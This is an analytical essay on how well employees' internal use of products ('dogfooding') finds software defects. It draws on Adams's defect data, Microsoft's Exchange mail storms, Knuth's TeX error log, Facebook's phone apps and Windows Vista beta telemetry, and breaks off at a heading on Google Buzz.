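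The two rarest groups contain 61.6% of the defects but cause 2.9% of the failures, while the two most frequent groups contain 1.4% of the defects and cause 53.7% of the failures. If employees used the software exactly as customers do for a combined 500 years, and the firm fixed every defect they triggered without adding new ones, the fixes would remove about 42% of the defects but prevent 96% of the failures, based on these figures. Internal use is therefore good at finding the few defects that would affect customers most often, but it misses most of the rare ones.

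Rare defects hardly matter to a typical customer, but they matter a good deal to a firm with a billion customers, since a defect that appears once in 5,000 years of use would still cause 200,000 failures a year. A company can therefore dogfood a product thoroughly, release it in good condition, and still hear at once about problems that no employee has seen.

Counting the bugs that employees find is a poor way to judge a dogfooding programme. Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987) argue in *Cleanroom Software Engineering* that error counts in general are a poor measure, because users see only the failures that errors cause, and a firm could remove most of the errors without users noticing. Fixing rare defects can even make a product worse. Cobb and Mills report that most of the failures Adams traced came from an earlier attempt to fix something else.

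Cobb and Mills used his figures to argue for tests drawn at random from expected use. They calculated that fixing a defect found by such tests would lengthen the time between failures about 21 times as much as fixing one found by tests designed to cover every path through the code. They were promoting their own development method, and the calculation assumes that path-covering tests find rare and frequent defects equally easily. The reasoning is still sound, because ordinary use is most likely to expose the defects that cause frequent failures. Dogfooding has this advantage to the extent that employees use the product as customers do.

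Ladkin drew a more pessimistic conclusion from Adams's work, arguing that testing could expose the causes of at most two-thirds of failures because about a third of the defects were too rare for statistical testing to find. But he treats a third of the defects as if they caused a third of the failures. In Cobb and Mills's table, the rarest third of defects causes less than 1% of failures.

In each of the nine products, the rarest group made up between 31% and 35% of the defects. These were mainframe products from the 1970s, however, and a year of use at an IBM customer's site was different from a year of using a phone app. The data also cover only defects that some customer had reported, so the true share of very rare ones was presumably higher. But these were finished products, and a new build probably contains more of the frequent defects, so early internal use would find more defects than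 the table suggests. Jones calls the data set tiny but says it is one of the few public ones that include usage.

### Where the model breaks down

Employees' chances of meeting a defect are not independent, because they often have the same model of laptop, the same security software and the same office network. Suppose 20,000 employees work on 40 standard computer setups, with 500 people on each, and a defect depends entirely on the setup. If it affects 1 setup in 10,000, the chance that any employee meets it is about 0.4%, compared with 86% if their chances were independent. The expected number of cases is still two, because when the defect does appear, it affects 500 people at once, which would be hard to dismiss as a fluke.

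Employees also learn to work around defects. Someone who finds that pasting a large table crashes the program soon stops pasting large tables, or saves first. In their models, Musa and Ackerman allow for the firm correcting defects as failures occur, but they assume that the usage profile stays the same. When people work around a defect, failures become less frequent even though nobody has repaired anything, and a manager watching the crash count could mistake this for progress. Employees may also avoid the whole feature and so miss its other defects.

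The product also changes during the trial, as Facebook's iPhone app did before each soak period. Earlier use is still evidence about code that stayed the same, but not about the latest fix. Because so many of the failures in Adams's data came from earlier fixes, the firm can't simply add up use from before and after a fix and treat the total as one long trial.

The formula also gives every failure equal weight. Mills and colleagues distinguish failures that stop the program, failures that make every later response wrong, and sporadic failures after which the program keeps working at least partly correctly. A misplaced icon that annoys 1 in 100 users may do less harm than a defect that deletes the files of 1 in 10,000. One version of Windows 10 deleted some users' files. Miranda and Bertolino recommend concentrating on the most common operations only when safety is not an issue.

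Ordinary use takes far too long to show that safety-critical software is reliable enough. According to Ladkin, international standards for the most critical systems in aircraft and power stations allow at most one dangerous failure in 100 million or even a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets the less strict of these limits would take 300 million hours of use without a dangerous failure. Twenty thousand employees working 2,000 hours a year would need seven and a half years, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

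### When a longer trial does not help

A firm can often make up for having few employees by letting them use a build for longer. If failures arrive at a steady rate, 1,000 people using a build for 20 days have the same chance of meeting a defect as 20,000 people using it for one day. The longer trial is better at catching a defect that appears only after a program has run for a week.

Exposure is the amount of use under the conditions in which the defect can appear. If it is zero, p is zero for every employee, and the formula gives a zero chance of detection however large n is and however long the trial lasts. Musa and Ackerman write, "A piece of software that is never executed never fails." Employees can also run the faulty code constantly without giving it the one input that makes it fail, as CrowdStrike's staff did with the faulty sensor.

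Even a large number of runs can miss many faults. Miranda and Bertolino created 10,000 test cases for each of three common Unix programs, which together contained 35 planted faults. The tests were spread evenly over the operations they had identified, and exposed 14 of the faults. Running the same tests again would presumably have missed the other 21, because a program normally gives the same result when it starts from the same state and receives the same input. Planted faults may be harder or easier to trigger than natural ones, so the proportion doesn't carry over to real products.

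More time does help if it brings new conditions. A five-week trial of accounting software will include the end of a month, while a one-week trial may not. But some conditions won't occur in any trial of reasonable length. In the email discussion to which Jones contributed, Ladkin asked what testing before the year 2000 could show about a system's behaviour afterwards. If everyone's computer is set to the current date, a year of use in 1998 doesn't expose the software to dates in 2000. Ladkin's answer was to design tests that cover both periods, which a tester can do in an afternoon by setting a computer's clock forward.

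## The defects that internal use catches well

Employees are most likely to catch and fix a defect before it reaches customers when it affects something they do every day, is obvious as soon as it happens, and disrupts the work of people who can repair it. They find such defects quickly, and the developers want them gone for their own sake. The documented cases fall into four main classes: crashes and hangs in everyday functions, failures when a whole company uses a system at once, faults in how parts built by different teams work together, and missing functions that make daily work impossible.

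### Crashes and hangs

Suppose a new mail program crashes once in every 100 times someone opens an attachment. If 1,000 employees each open one in a morning, about ten will see the crash, and the chance that nobody does is less than 1 in 20,000. A hang, in which the program stops responding, is nearly as obvious.

Employees can also help find crashes without reporting them, because the program can send a report itself. Rossi and colleagues explain that Facebook's phone app automatically sends the company a report whenever it crashes. If the crash rate exceeds a set limit, software adds the crash to the list of launch-blocking issues. If the crash happened close to recently changed code, the developer who made the change gets a message.

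Rossi and colleagues analysed Facebook's records from January 2009 to May 2016, though they found those from before 2012 too noisy to draw much from. The Android app's alpha version crashed roughly ten times as often as the public version. The crash rate fell clearly between alpha and beta, and the occasional spikes in the beta did not appear in the public version. From 2012 on, each release contained at most one critical issue, meaning a problem that Facebook had to deal with immediately. That stayed true as the number of changes developers made each month grew.

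However, the alpha and beta users were outsiders, so the crash figures support releasing software in stages but don't isolate what employees contributed. They don't isolate the outside users' contribution either, because Facebook built the alpha from the master copy before the release engineers had stabilised the code. Automated tests and the developers' own corrections would have closed some of the tenfold gap without any users. Rossi and colleagues say their data show that dogfooding and feedback from alpha and beta users are critical to quality, but these figures can't establish that for dogfooding.

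Their paper allows a rough comparison between Facebook's iPhone app and its Android app, which got much less internal use because employees mostly preferred iPhones. The table gives the number of less serious problems in released software per 10,000 changes, calculated from the paper's trend lines.

| Software | Medium-priority issues | Low-priority issues |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone app | 2.6 | 9.7 |
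| Android app | 3 | 12 |
| All Facebook software | 61 | 13 |

The iPhone app had 13% fewer medium-priority issues than the Android app and 19% fewer low-priority ones. We would expect this if employees' use helped, but the difference is small and has another likely cause. Rossi and colleagues suggest that the Android app had more issues because Android runs on hundreds of different devices.

Both phone apps did far better on medium-priority issues than Facebook's software as a whole. Longer dogfooding is only one possible explanation. Employees used each phone version for days, compared with hours for a website update, but the apps also had a contracted team of about 100 manual testers and a laboratory of real phones, and the company had more reason to be careful with software it could not easily withdraw.

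### A whole company on one mail system

Some failures appear only when thousands of people use the same server at once, so the formula for the chance of meeting a defect, which treats each employee as a separate trial, doesn't apply to them. A large firm that runs its own server software creates this load through its employees' normal work, and everyone there, including the software's developers, notices when the server fails.

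Microsoft moved its email to Exchange between 1993 and 1996. Until then its mail had run on Xenix, its own version of Unix. The company already sold a product called Microsoft Mail, but the only employees who used it were its developers, and they used it only to read mail held on the Xenix servers. During the move, Microsoft tried Exchange in an internal test environment called "Dogfood". After the move, a serious fault in Exchange could stop the whole company's mail.

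Bliss, who was writing training courses about Exchange at Microsoft at the time, dates the best-known failure to 14 October 1997 in *I Survived Bedlam3* (2013). Larry Osterman, an NT engineer, gives the fullest account in Microsoft's *Me Too!* (2004).

A developer in Microsoft's internal IT department had created several distribution lists, each containing about a quarter of the company's mailboxes. Mail sent to a list's address went to all its members. Osterman thought the lists were for a new tool for communicating with employees, while Bliss remembers that they were for managing security permissions and that nobody ever meant to send mail to them.

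One morning an employee noticed they were on a list called "Bedlam DL3" and wrote to the whole list asking to be taken off it. Some members replied to everyone with "Me too!", and others replied to everyone to say that people should stop doing so.

Osterman estimated the result in four steps:

1. If 1,000 of the 13,000 members replied, and each reply went to all 13,000, that made 13 million messages.
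2. If 200 of those people had set their mail program to request receipts, which confirm that a message has arrived or that someone has opened it, each of their replies produced 13,000 receipts. That added 2.6 million messages.
3. Each message carried a hidden list of addresses that the servers used for delivery. With 130 addresses of 100 bytes each, this came to about 13 KB, even if the message itself was empty.
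4. Some 15 million messages of 13 KB each made 195 GB of traffic, in about an hour.

These estimates rest on assumed numbers, and they don't entirely fit together. Osterman describes 130 addresses as 10% of the list, but 10% of 13,000 is 1,300, which would make the traffic ten times as great. He also once gives the size of the list as 25,000. Microsoft had well over 100,000 mailboxes when he wrote, and a quarter of 100,000 is 25,000, so he may have confused Microsoft's size in 2004 with its size in 1997. Bliss gives the same totals for messages and traffic, but he wrote nine years after Osterman and probably took them from him.

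Osterman thought Exchange could easily handle 15.6 million messages, but the hidden addresses and a bug in the message transfer agent, which moves mail between servers, made the problem worse. The agent crashed whenever it received a message with more than 8,000 recipients, but only after delivering it to the first 8,000. The message was still waiting when the agent restarted, so the agent delivered it to the same 8,000 people and crashed again. Switching the agent off only postponed the problem, because another part of Exchange kept the undelivered mail and passed it over as soon as the agent came back.

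Bliss was not on the list, but his mail stopped too. Microsoft repaired the transfer agent and tried to clear the waiting messages. The system recovered after about two days of constant work. Microsoft then added an Exchange setting that limits the number of recipients per message.

Like the defects that employees usually catch, the storm was impossible to miss and hit the people who could repair it. Unlike them, it was not frequent. Employees had used Exchange every day without triggering the crash, presumably because they had no reason to write to so many people at once. A tester could have found the crash by sending a single message to 8,001 addresses. The rest of the storm would have been harder to foresee because it depended on how annoyed people behave.

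It is also doubtful that employees caught this defect before customers had it. A Microsoft support article describes the transfer agent failing repeatedly in Exchange 5.0 during a "mailstorm" on a very large distribution list, and it offers customers a service pack, a set of fixes for a product they already have. The article doesn't mention Bedlam or the 8,000-recipient threshold, so it might concern a different bug, though the symptoms match closely. Bliss, however, recalls that Microsoft had only just introduced Exchange 5.0 internally, which makes the storm sound like a trial of an unfinished product.

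If it was the same bug, the storm was an outage in a product that customers already had, so internal use failed to meet the last of the five conditions, repair before release. It may still have helped those customers. Probably few of them had a list of 13,000 people, so many could have installed the fix before they ran into the problem. Microsoft's staff were useful as an unusually large and demanding customer whose complaints reached the developers at once.

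### Parts that different teams built

Two parts of a system can each pass their tests and still fail together, because each team tests its part against its own assumptions about how the other works. Everyday use combines the finished parts in ways neither team planned.

Microsoft's next big email storm, in September 2006, is a good example. Osterman described it a couple of days later in *It's Bedlam all over again…* (2006). Somebody had accidentally given all 2,500 members of an internal list permission to send mail in the list's name. One of them sent the list a message that also appeared to come from the list, realised the mistake, and tried to recall it.

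Outlook, the program employees use to read their mail, processes a recall on each recipient's computer and then notifies the sender whether it worked. In this case the sender was the list, so 2,500 copies of Outlook each sent a reply to 2,500 people, producing 6.25 million messages, or about 36 GB. Both programs worked correctly when Outlook replied to the sender and Exchange passed the list's mail on to its members, but the combination was disastrous. The list was about security, and its members sent it more messages guessing who was testing the company's defences.

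Mail backed up for several hours, but the servers did not crash, and Osterman was impressed. Some of the servers were running Exchange 2007, which was not yet on sale, so the storm put it under a heavy load before customers got it.

It is less clear that the lessons of 1997 made the difference. The list had 2,500 members, well below the 8,000 recipients needed to trigger the old crash, and Osterman's figures imply less than a fifth of the 1997 traffic. The servers had presumably also improved a lot in nine years. The new limit on recipients did not end such storms. CBS News reported a later one that caught more than 11,000 of the company's staff and reminded veteran employees of Bedlam.

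### Missing functions and small improvements

People who use a product for their daily work can discover missing functions that a tester's checklist also leaves out. In about 1999, the developers of the Mozilla web browser applied the label "Dogfood" to a report that the browser lacked proxy authentication, the ability to log in to the server through which some offices reach the internet. In an office that required this login, the browser couldn't open any outside page, so nobody there could have used it for real work.

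Most missing functions are less serious. The program does its job but wastes users' time, and they get used to it. *The Errors of TeX* (Knuth, 1989) is the best record of how such gaps are discovered. Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote the typesetting program TeX to produce his own textbooks. He was one person using his own program rather than a firm using its product, but he kept far better records than most firms have published.

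For ten years Knuth wrote down nearly every change he made after first running the program, 867 in all. He counted each one as an error, even if it added something new, because a perfect design would not have needed it. He sorted them into 15 lettered categories. Nine were for bugs, which he had to correct. They included trivial typos (T), forgotten functions (F), mismatches between modules (M) and surprises (S), his name for unforeseen interactions between parts of the program. The other six were for enhancements, such as greater efficiency (E), better-looking output (Q) and more helpful responses to the user (I).

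Knuth spent 18 days in March 1978 testing and correcting TeX, and made the first 237 entries in his log, most of them bugs. Then he began typing the second volume of his textbook. Between 13 May and 22 June he typeset about 250 pages and made 69 more entries, 29 for bugs and 40 for enhancements, or about one enhancement for every six pages. He changed his mind about what TeX should do more often during real use than during initial testing, when he had mainly found places where it failed to do what he intended.

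One such improvement concerned missing closing brackets. If a user forgot one, TeX carried on in the wrong mode and might not detect the mistake until much later, when it was hard to trace. After several months and several hundred pages, Knuth made TeX keep track of such "runaways". Not every good idea came from use, though. During the initial testing, he had already thought of letting users insert a correction when TeX stopped at an error, so that they didn't have to start again. He believed this had saved him hundreds of hours.

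Knuth concluded that the designer of a new system should also program it, be its first large-scale user, and write its first manual. Otherwise, he wrote, "literally hundreds of improvements would never have been made". This is only his opinion, since he had no version of TeX developed another way for comparison, but the reasoning is plausible. Ordinary users who lose ten minutes to a missing bracket may blame themselves, while a designer can tell that the program could have helped and knows roughly how hard the change would be.

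Typing the textbook kept giving Knuth ideas until about page 500, but the last 200 pages were "just drudgework". Other kinds of use revealed weaknesses that typing the textbook probably would not have. When he wrote the first manual, he thought of an enhancement every six or seven pages. In August 1978 he gave a draft of it to 45 people, and they made mistakes he had not anticipated. "New users find new bugs," he wrote. One of his changes caused trouble only if a short formula contained a character from font number 11 in a particular place, and within a week a user had typed such a formula.

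Other bugs survived years of successful use. Knuth made a serious mistake in how TeX stored user-defined commands, and part of it remained for about three years because normal documents, including his own complicated books, didn't combine definitions in the way that exposed it. He thought he would have found it at the start with a "torture test", a document deliberately written to strain the program in ways no normal document would. He had once measured the difference with a compiler. Compiling a large real application left more than half of the compiler's instructions unused, while a test program he designed to strain it left only 10% unused.

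### Studies that count who found what

Knuth's log is unusual because most of the evidence for dogfooding consists of stories that firms and their engineers tell about themselves, sometimes years later. People are more likely to remember and write about a storm that stopped the company's mail for two days than a crash that a colleague fixed the same afternoon. The stories therefore show that employees can find these kinds of defects, but not how often they do. There also seems to be no controlled comparison in which a firm gives some versions to its employees first, withholds others, and counts the defects that reach customers.

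Two studies come closer by counting defects by who reported them. Mäntylä's *Who Tested My Software?* covers three medium-sized firms that make software for engineers. Specialised testers, developers, managers, salespeople and consultants all reported defects. The firms were most likely to fix defects reported by developers and least likely to fix those reported by specialised testers. At one firm, the fix rates were 78% for developers and 58% for specialised testers. At another, they were 57% for developers and 36% for two hired testing consultants. The third firm had no specialised testers.

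This fits the idea that a defect gets fixed when it bothers somebody who can fix it. But developers may mainly report defects they already intend to fix, or may know better than testers which reports their colleagues will accept. The study is also not really about dogfooding, because these firms made specialised products for other companies' engineers. Their employees came closest to real use when preparing customer demonstrations, and two of the firms said their consultants found many defects that way.

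In *Social dogfood*, Dunne and Malone examined about 2,000 defects in an online system for messages and meetings, over 22 months and 15 releases. Before release, one specialised testing team found 48% of the defects. After release, customers found 81%, even though the company's own staff were using the product too.

That is weak evidence against dogfooding before release, because customers could not find defects that employees had already found and the company had fixed. Customers may also have greatly outnumbered employees. The pre-release results don't show how well dogfooding works either, because they are broken down by team and don't separate defects that people met in their own work from those they found by testing.

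In the study, 31% of the defects reported in the first four weeks after a release came in the first week and about 21% in the second. Dunne and Malone recommend a two-week trial before each release, with employees and a varied group of outside testers. If these testers used the product as much as customers do, and in the same ways, the figures suggest they would find about half of the defects that otherwise appear in the first month.

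A firm could learn much more by recording whether someone found each pre-release defect while working or while testing. Some firms already collect much of this. Facebook's task database, for example, has separate types for crashes, user-reported problems and failed tests, but Rossi and colleagues did not publish the number of each.

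## Employees' equipment and settings differ from customers'

In 2012 Apple released a maps program that was accurate around its headquarters in Cupertino, California, and much less accurate elsewhere. Apple had tested it internally in Cupertino, where "the maps for here were pretty darn good" for people who lived there, as TechCentral.ie's *Apple Maps is the reason the iOS public beta exists* (2016) quotes the Apple executive Eddy Cue. Employees presumably used the maps as customers did, to find addresses and drive to them, but mostly within one small area. More testers in Cupertino would have checked the same accurate streets. Apple later began giving the public unfinished versions of the iPhone's operating system.

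Equipment and settings, like location, vary less at work than among customers. Standard laptops, security software and language settings are cheaper for a firm to support, but each can hide a defect. A program that needs 200 MB of memory runs well on a phone with 3 GB but crashes on one with 140 MB. A program that cancels a download after ten seconds may never reach that limit on an office network. If the German label for a button is too long to fit, only people using the program in German see it cut off. An antivirus program that inspects every file can make another program freeze, but only on computers that have both.

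Rossi and colleagues write that Facebook's contracted manual testers were responsible for checking how the phone apps looked in each new language. The company did not rely on its employees' everyday use for this.

### Better hardware, different habits and unusual settings

Employees can easily misjudge how fast a product will be for customers. In *The Evolving Landscape of Software Performance Engineering*, Kudrjavets, Thomas and Nagappan (2022) draw on five years of work at a large online company they don't name. Their work included tracking the startup time, memory use and responsiveness of a collection of phone apps. They found dogfooding valuable, but give three reasons for considering engineers a biased sample for detecting performance regressions.

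Engineers tend to have better hardware than the average user. Suppose a change doubles the work an app does when it starts. On a new phone the wait might go from 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, which few people would notice, while on an old phone it might go from 3 to 6 seconds.

Engineers also use the product differently from customers. Someone who opens an app 50 times a day usually finds it still in the phone's memory, so it appears at once. A customer who opens it twice a week waits for a full start nearly every time.

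Finally, engineers often use unusual settings, such as particular feature flags, a mode that records what the program is doing, or a debug build, which contains extra checks for finding faults. Recording and extra checks usually slow a program down, which can offset the speed gained from better hardware. An employee may put up with a slow app because they assume, sometimes wrongly, that customers will get a faster one.

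Feature flags can also make customers' settings differ from employees'. Kudrjavets and colleagues note that N flags allow 2^N combinations. Twenty flags allow more than a million, and a product may have hundreds. Facebook could set its flags by phone model, country or language, according to Rossi and colleagues, so some customers could have a combination that no employee had ever run.

Kudrjavets and colleagues conclude that dogfooding reveals obvious performance problems early but poorly predicts what an average user will experience. This seems right, since any employee will notice an app that takes 20 seconds to open, but hardly any will notice one that has become 5% slower, and those who do can't tell how much slower it is on a cheap phone. However, the researchers base their conclusion on yearly group discussions among engineers and on internal documents, and they give no count of the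 regressions that employees caught or missed. They also report that performance work at the company had come to rely mainly on data collected after release.

### iPhones at Facebook

Facebook once gave its employees iPhones for daily use, according to 9to5Google. By 2012 it wanted more of them on Android, and posters at its headquarters urged staff to "droidfood", meaning to dogfood the Android app. A spokesperson said that employees could choose their phones, but that the company still had more iPhones than Android phones in use (NBC Los Angeles, *Facebook Asking Employees to Droidfood*). The spokesperson attributed this to multi-year phone contracts and the company's early focus on its iPhone app.

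Facebook's customers had very different phones. *Year class*, a Facebook engineering article from about 2014, reports that more than half a billion people a month used Facebook on more than 10,000 models of Android device. Engineers gave each model a "year class", the year in which its memory and processor would have made it a high-end phone. For example, an Alcatel phone that one engineer bought at a market in Mexico was released in 2012 but belonged to the class of 2010. About two-thirds of the phones connected to Facebook were equivalent to phones released in 2011 or earlier.

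Year class mattered for reliability as well as speed. Sourov (2014), in slides for a talk called *Improving Facebook and Instagram in Emerging Markets*, reported that the share of users who had a crash in a given week was 3.1 times as high in the worst class as in the best ones. The slides also gave average network delays of 280 milliseconds in the United States, 500 in India and more than 850 in Brazil, even though fast 3G connections were far more common in Brazil than in India. One of Sourov's takeaways for other developers was "You are not like other people".

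An employee who switched from an iPhone to the latest Android phone could find defects in the Android app, but not those that appeared only on phones with one processor core and little memory.

### Facebook Home

The best-known product failure that people have blamed on Facebook employees' use of iPhones is Home, which the company released in spring 2013. Home replaced the lock screen, home screen and app launcher on some Android phones with Facebook's own versions. It had only about a million downloads in its first month. Josh Constine of the news site TechCrunch reported that some of the people who had built and tested Home normally carried iPhones. He argued that they had therefore failed to realise how much Android users cared about three features it left out: widgets, which show live information on the home screen; a dock, which keeps favourite apps in view; and app folders.

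Gruber (2013), who writes a blog about Apple, disagreed with Constine's report. He argued that iPhones also had a dock and folders, so employees who used iPhones should have noticed that Home lacked them. Their use of iPhones could explain only the missing widgets. Gruber thought Home had failed because nobody wanted it. One of its designers still seemed to be posting messages from an iPhone, which Gruber took as a sign that Facebook's own people didn't want it either.

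His objection is good but may not be decisive. Someone who carries an iPhone and tries Home on a second phone probably has few apps on that phone, and so little need for folders. Regular Android users on the team might well have asked for the missing features before release. But Home could have had all three features and still failed, and Constine's report covers only "some" of the people involved. The case shows that a company can build a product for equipment that some of its makers don't normally use, but it is weak evidence that this is why the product failed.

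### Getting employees onto customers' equipment

In 2013 a team of Facebook product managers and engineers went to Africa, bought several Android phones and tried the latest version of the app on them. According to Facebook, slow, unreliable networks and the phones' lack of memory combined to cause long waits and constant crashes. The team used up its monthly data plans in 40 minutes. Engineers later traced the main problems to design choices that did little harm on fast phones with good connections.

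| Problem | Cause | Result that Facebook reported |
|---|---|---|
| Slow start on older phones | Too many features started at once for a single processor core | Start times fell by more than 50% in six months |
| High data use | The app downloaded images at full resolution in case the user zoomed in | Data use fell by 50% |
| Missing images | The app coped badly with connections that came and went | Reports of slow or failed image loads fell by almost 90% in a year |
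| Customers stuck on old versions | Their phones had too little storage for an upgrade | The app became 65% smaller |

The figures come from Facebook, and its engineers might have made some of these improvements without the trip. Still, this is the clearest case in Facebook's history of customers' equipment exposing problems that office use had not. The trip was closer to testing than to dogfooding, because the team travelled to examine the app.

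In October 2015 Facebook tried to show employees what its app was like on slow networks. On "2G Tuesdays", they saw a pop-up with an option to make their app behave as if it were on 2G, an old type of mobile connection on which a web page could take several minutes to load. The slow connection lasted an hour and was voluntary, according to 9to5Google's *Too many Facebook staffers prefer iPhones, company says* (2015).

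Facebook's developers already had tools for simulating bad networks. Facebook's *Building for emerging markets* (2015) explains that these tools did not help with everyday decisions about how a product should look and work, and that the company wanted employees to empathise with people on slow connections. In Business Insider's *Facebook will give employees super slow Internet speeds every Tuesday*, Tom Alison, an engineering director, recalled that when he first opened Facebook over 2G, "it felt like parts of the product were just broken".

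There seem to be no published data on how many employees accepted the offer, which defects they found or what Facebook changed as a result. An hour a week is little exposure, at most 2.5% of a 40-hour week, and the scheme reproduced only one of the conditions the team had met in Africa. An employee with a new phone and a simulated 2G connection still has plenty of memory, so a crash that needs both a slow network and a nearly full phone won't happen. 2G Tuesdays may have influenced how employees designed features, which was their stated purpose, but they are poor evidence that simulating one of its customers' difficulties lets a firm find the defects they encounter.

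Persuading Facebook employees to switch to Android phones was slow. NBC Los Angeles reported in 2012 that more staff now had Android phones, but that some had kept their iPhones as well. Those employees could still do most of their everyday browsing on the iPhone. In November 2015 the chief product officer, Chris Cox, told a large part of his team to switch. People, "when left up to their own devices, will often prefer an iPhone", he said, and he wanted his team to report bugs from the version most customers used.

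His order apparently did not end the imbalance. Rossi and colleagues, whose data run to May 2016, still describe employees' preference for iPhones as a problem that made outside testers more important for Android. They don't say how many employees had switched, so we can't tell from their paper how much the order helped.

### Why Windows Vista seemed to be getting worse

Microsoft has published much better measurements of how a trial group's habits can distort the results. They come from beta releases to outsiders, but they also show why employees' results are hard to interpret. Xue, Li and colleagues (2011), most of them from the company's Windows reliability team, report the measurements in *Predicting the Reliability of Mass-Market Software in the Marketplace*. The paper uses telemetry from more than 3 million users over more than three years, covering Windows Vista, its first service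 pack (SP1) and Windows 7.

The team measured how many times a day applications crashed or hung on each machine during the first 15 days after installation. They counted a hang only if an application did not respond for at least five seconds and the user then closed it. Before averaging, they dropped the 1% of machines with the most failures and the 1% with the fewest, because some beta machines ran automated tests and could fail many times in a short period.

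By this measure Vista became less reliable between its second beta and the release candidate, and less reliable again in the finished version. That made no sense to the team, since engineers had made thousands of reliability improvements along the way. The team suspected that people were using the versions differently, so they compared machines that installed Beta 2 in June 2006 with machines that installed the finished version in February 2007. They counted how many of the 1,000 most popular applications not included with Windows each machine had run.

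| Use in the first 15 days | Beta 2 | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Ran no outside applications | 18% | 24% |
| Ran 1 to 3 | 45% | 6% |
| Ran 10 or more | 6% | 44% |
| Switched on for less than a day in total | 30% | 8% |

The 24% of machines that ran no outside applications after Vista's release were probably demonstration models in shops, and they disappeared from the data within a few months. Apart from these, customers ran their usual programs on Vista for five to eight hours a day, while many beta users installed it, looked at it and then stopped using it. A small group of beta machines ran almost continuously but with few applications. The team thought these were idle, or belonged to hardware and software makers running automated tests.

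The finished Windows Vista had more failures per machine than Beta 2, even though it was the better product, because machines running Beta 2 did less and so had fewer chances to fail.

People used the SP1 release candidate in January 2008 much as customers used the finished version that September, and the two versions had similar failure rates. With Windows 7, the beta and release candidate groups again used the software differently, and the release candidate looked less reliable than the earlier beta.

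### Correcting for who took part

A simple example with two kinds of user shows how this happens. Suppose light users' machines fail 0.1 times a day and heavy users' machines 0.5 times a day. If 90% of beta users are light and 10% are heavy, the average is:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14 failures a day

Now suppose that the market is 40% light users and 60% heavy users. With exactly the same software, customers will see:

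0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34 failures a day

The beta result is less than half the true figure, and it can also move in the wrong direction. Suppose engineers remove a fifth of all failures before the next beta, so that the rates fall to 0.08 for light users and 0.4 for heavy users. By then, however, more people trust the product, and 40% of the beta users are heavy users. The average rises from 0.14 to about 0.21, and a manager looking only at the averages would conclude that the fixes had made the product worse. Weighting both betas by the market's proportions of light and heavy users correctly shows a fall from 0.34 to about 0.27.

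Xue and colleagues did the same with ten groups instead of two. They described each machine by the number of outside applications it had run and the total time it had been on. They then used the k-means algorithm to sort the machines into ten groups, keeping the squared distances between machines and their group's centre as small as possible. In one set of Vista customers, for example, 18% of machines belonged to a group centred on 7 applications and 2.7 days of use, and 5.3% to one centred on 21.5 applications and 7.6 days.

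The team then built a new sample from the beta machines, counting some machines more than once so that each group had the same share as in the market. In the two-group example, a beta with 900 light users and 100 heavy users would keep each light user once. The heavy users would have to fill 1,350 places to make up 60% of the new sample, so the team would count half of them 13 times and half 14 times. The failure rate of the new sample is the corrected estimate.

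For Vista, the correction removed the apparent decline. The gap between the release candidate's measured failure rate and the finished product's fell from 48.5% to 21.9% for crashes and from 50.6% to 12.6% for hangs. The correction made less difference for SP1, as it should have, because the two groups were already similar. There, the gap fell from 3.1% to 2.6% for crashes and from 16.9% to 10.2% for hangs.

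These are large improvements, but for Vista the team took the market's proportions from a year of data on the finished product, which nobody could have had before its release. For Windows 7 they used the proportions among SP1 users, as a real forecast would have to, but the paper gives no error figures for Windows 7. Some of the remaining error for Vista may come from fixes engineers made between the release candidate and the finished version, rather than from the method.

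The study also provides little evidence about the failures that depend most on equipment. It left out crashes of the whole operating system because application crashes and hangs were 20 to 50 times as common. Those system crashes often come from hardware or from drivers, the programs that control it. The study also excluded people who gave up within 15 days, so someone who could not get the screen to work and went back to the old version after a day would not appear in the results.

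A follow-up by Li, Kivett and colleagues (2011), *Characterizing the Differences Between Pre- and Post- Release Versions of Software*, expanded the set of characteristics to 18, using data from millions of Windows users, and this time included crashes of the whole system. Five characteristics mattered most: the number of applications a machine ran, whether its manufacturer had installed Windows, whether Windows was the 64-bit version, and whether the machine belonged to either of two groups defined by language and region. All five differed between beta users and customers, and adjusting for them made predictions about 59% more accurate.

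### Why the correction failed for Microsoft's own staff

The same telemetry covered Microsoft's employees. Xue and colleagues say they have evidence that their correction doesn't work for employees. They believe this is because employees' hardware and software were too standardised, and mention that the entire Windows organisation used a single antivirus product. They don't publish the evidence, so it isn't clear how far off the corrected figures were or whether uniform machines were the only cause.

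Their explanation is plausible, and the two-group example can show how it works. Suppose heavy users' machines fail 0.5 times a day on average because a third of them have an antivirus program that clashes with a popular application. Those machines fail 1.1 times a day and the other heavy users' machines only 0.2 times. The company's employees include plenty of heavy users, but they all have a different antivirus program, which causes no clash. If the company adjusts its employees' results to match the market's 40% light users and 60% heavy users, it gets:

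0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.16 failures a day

The true figure is still 0.34. Counting an employee's computer 13 times gives it more influence on the average, but all 13 copies have the same antivirus program. The company can't detect the error from the calculation, because its sample now matches the market exactly in the one respect it measured. If the standard antivirus program happened to be the one that clashed, the estimate would be 0.70, about twice the true figure.

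The company could also adjust for which antivirus program customers use. It would then find that heavy users with the troublesome program make up 20% of the market, but that none of its employees are in this group. The correction weights each group's results by its share of the market divided by its share of the sample, which for this group would mean dividing by zero. The company would learn which customers it has no data on, but to find out how often their computers fail, it would have to include some of those computers in the trial.

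Outside testers can supply the equipment and settings that employees lack, if there are enough testers and the firm doesn't choose them too narrowly. ESET, a security software company, lets anyone download its betas. *A Large-Scale Comparative Study of Beta Testers and Regular Users* compares tens of thousands of its beta testers with about half a million regular users, excluding installations on ESET's own network. The two groups had very similar equipment. Only 52 regular users, or 0.01%, had a combination of processor speed, memory, Windows version and 32-bit or 64-bit system that no beta tester had. These categories are broad, and the comparison did not cover printers, drivers or other installed programs. Still, few firms could match that range with their employees' computers.

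The testers differed from regular users mainly in where they lived. Testers were more likely to be in Europe and South America, and regular users in Asia, Africa and Oceania. ESET could correct for much of this by giving more weight to its testers in India, Iran and Egypt, which were among the most common countries in both groups. Apple's employees in Cupertino could not have corrected their maps this way, however they weighted their own reports.

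## Employees' knowledge, purposes and position differ from customers'

An employee with the same phone, settings and home town as a customer can still overlook a defect because it doesn't look like one to them. The program works as its designers intended, and it harms or confuses nobody in the office. The third of the five conditions, that somebody notices something wrong, then fails, and it can fail for thousands of people at once.

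### Google Buzz

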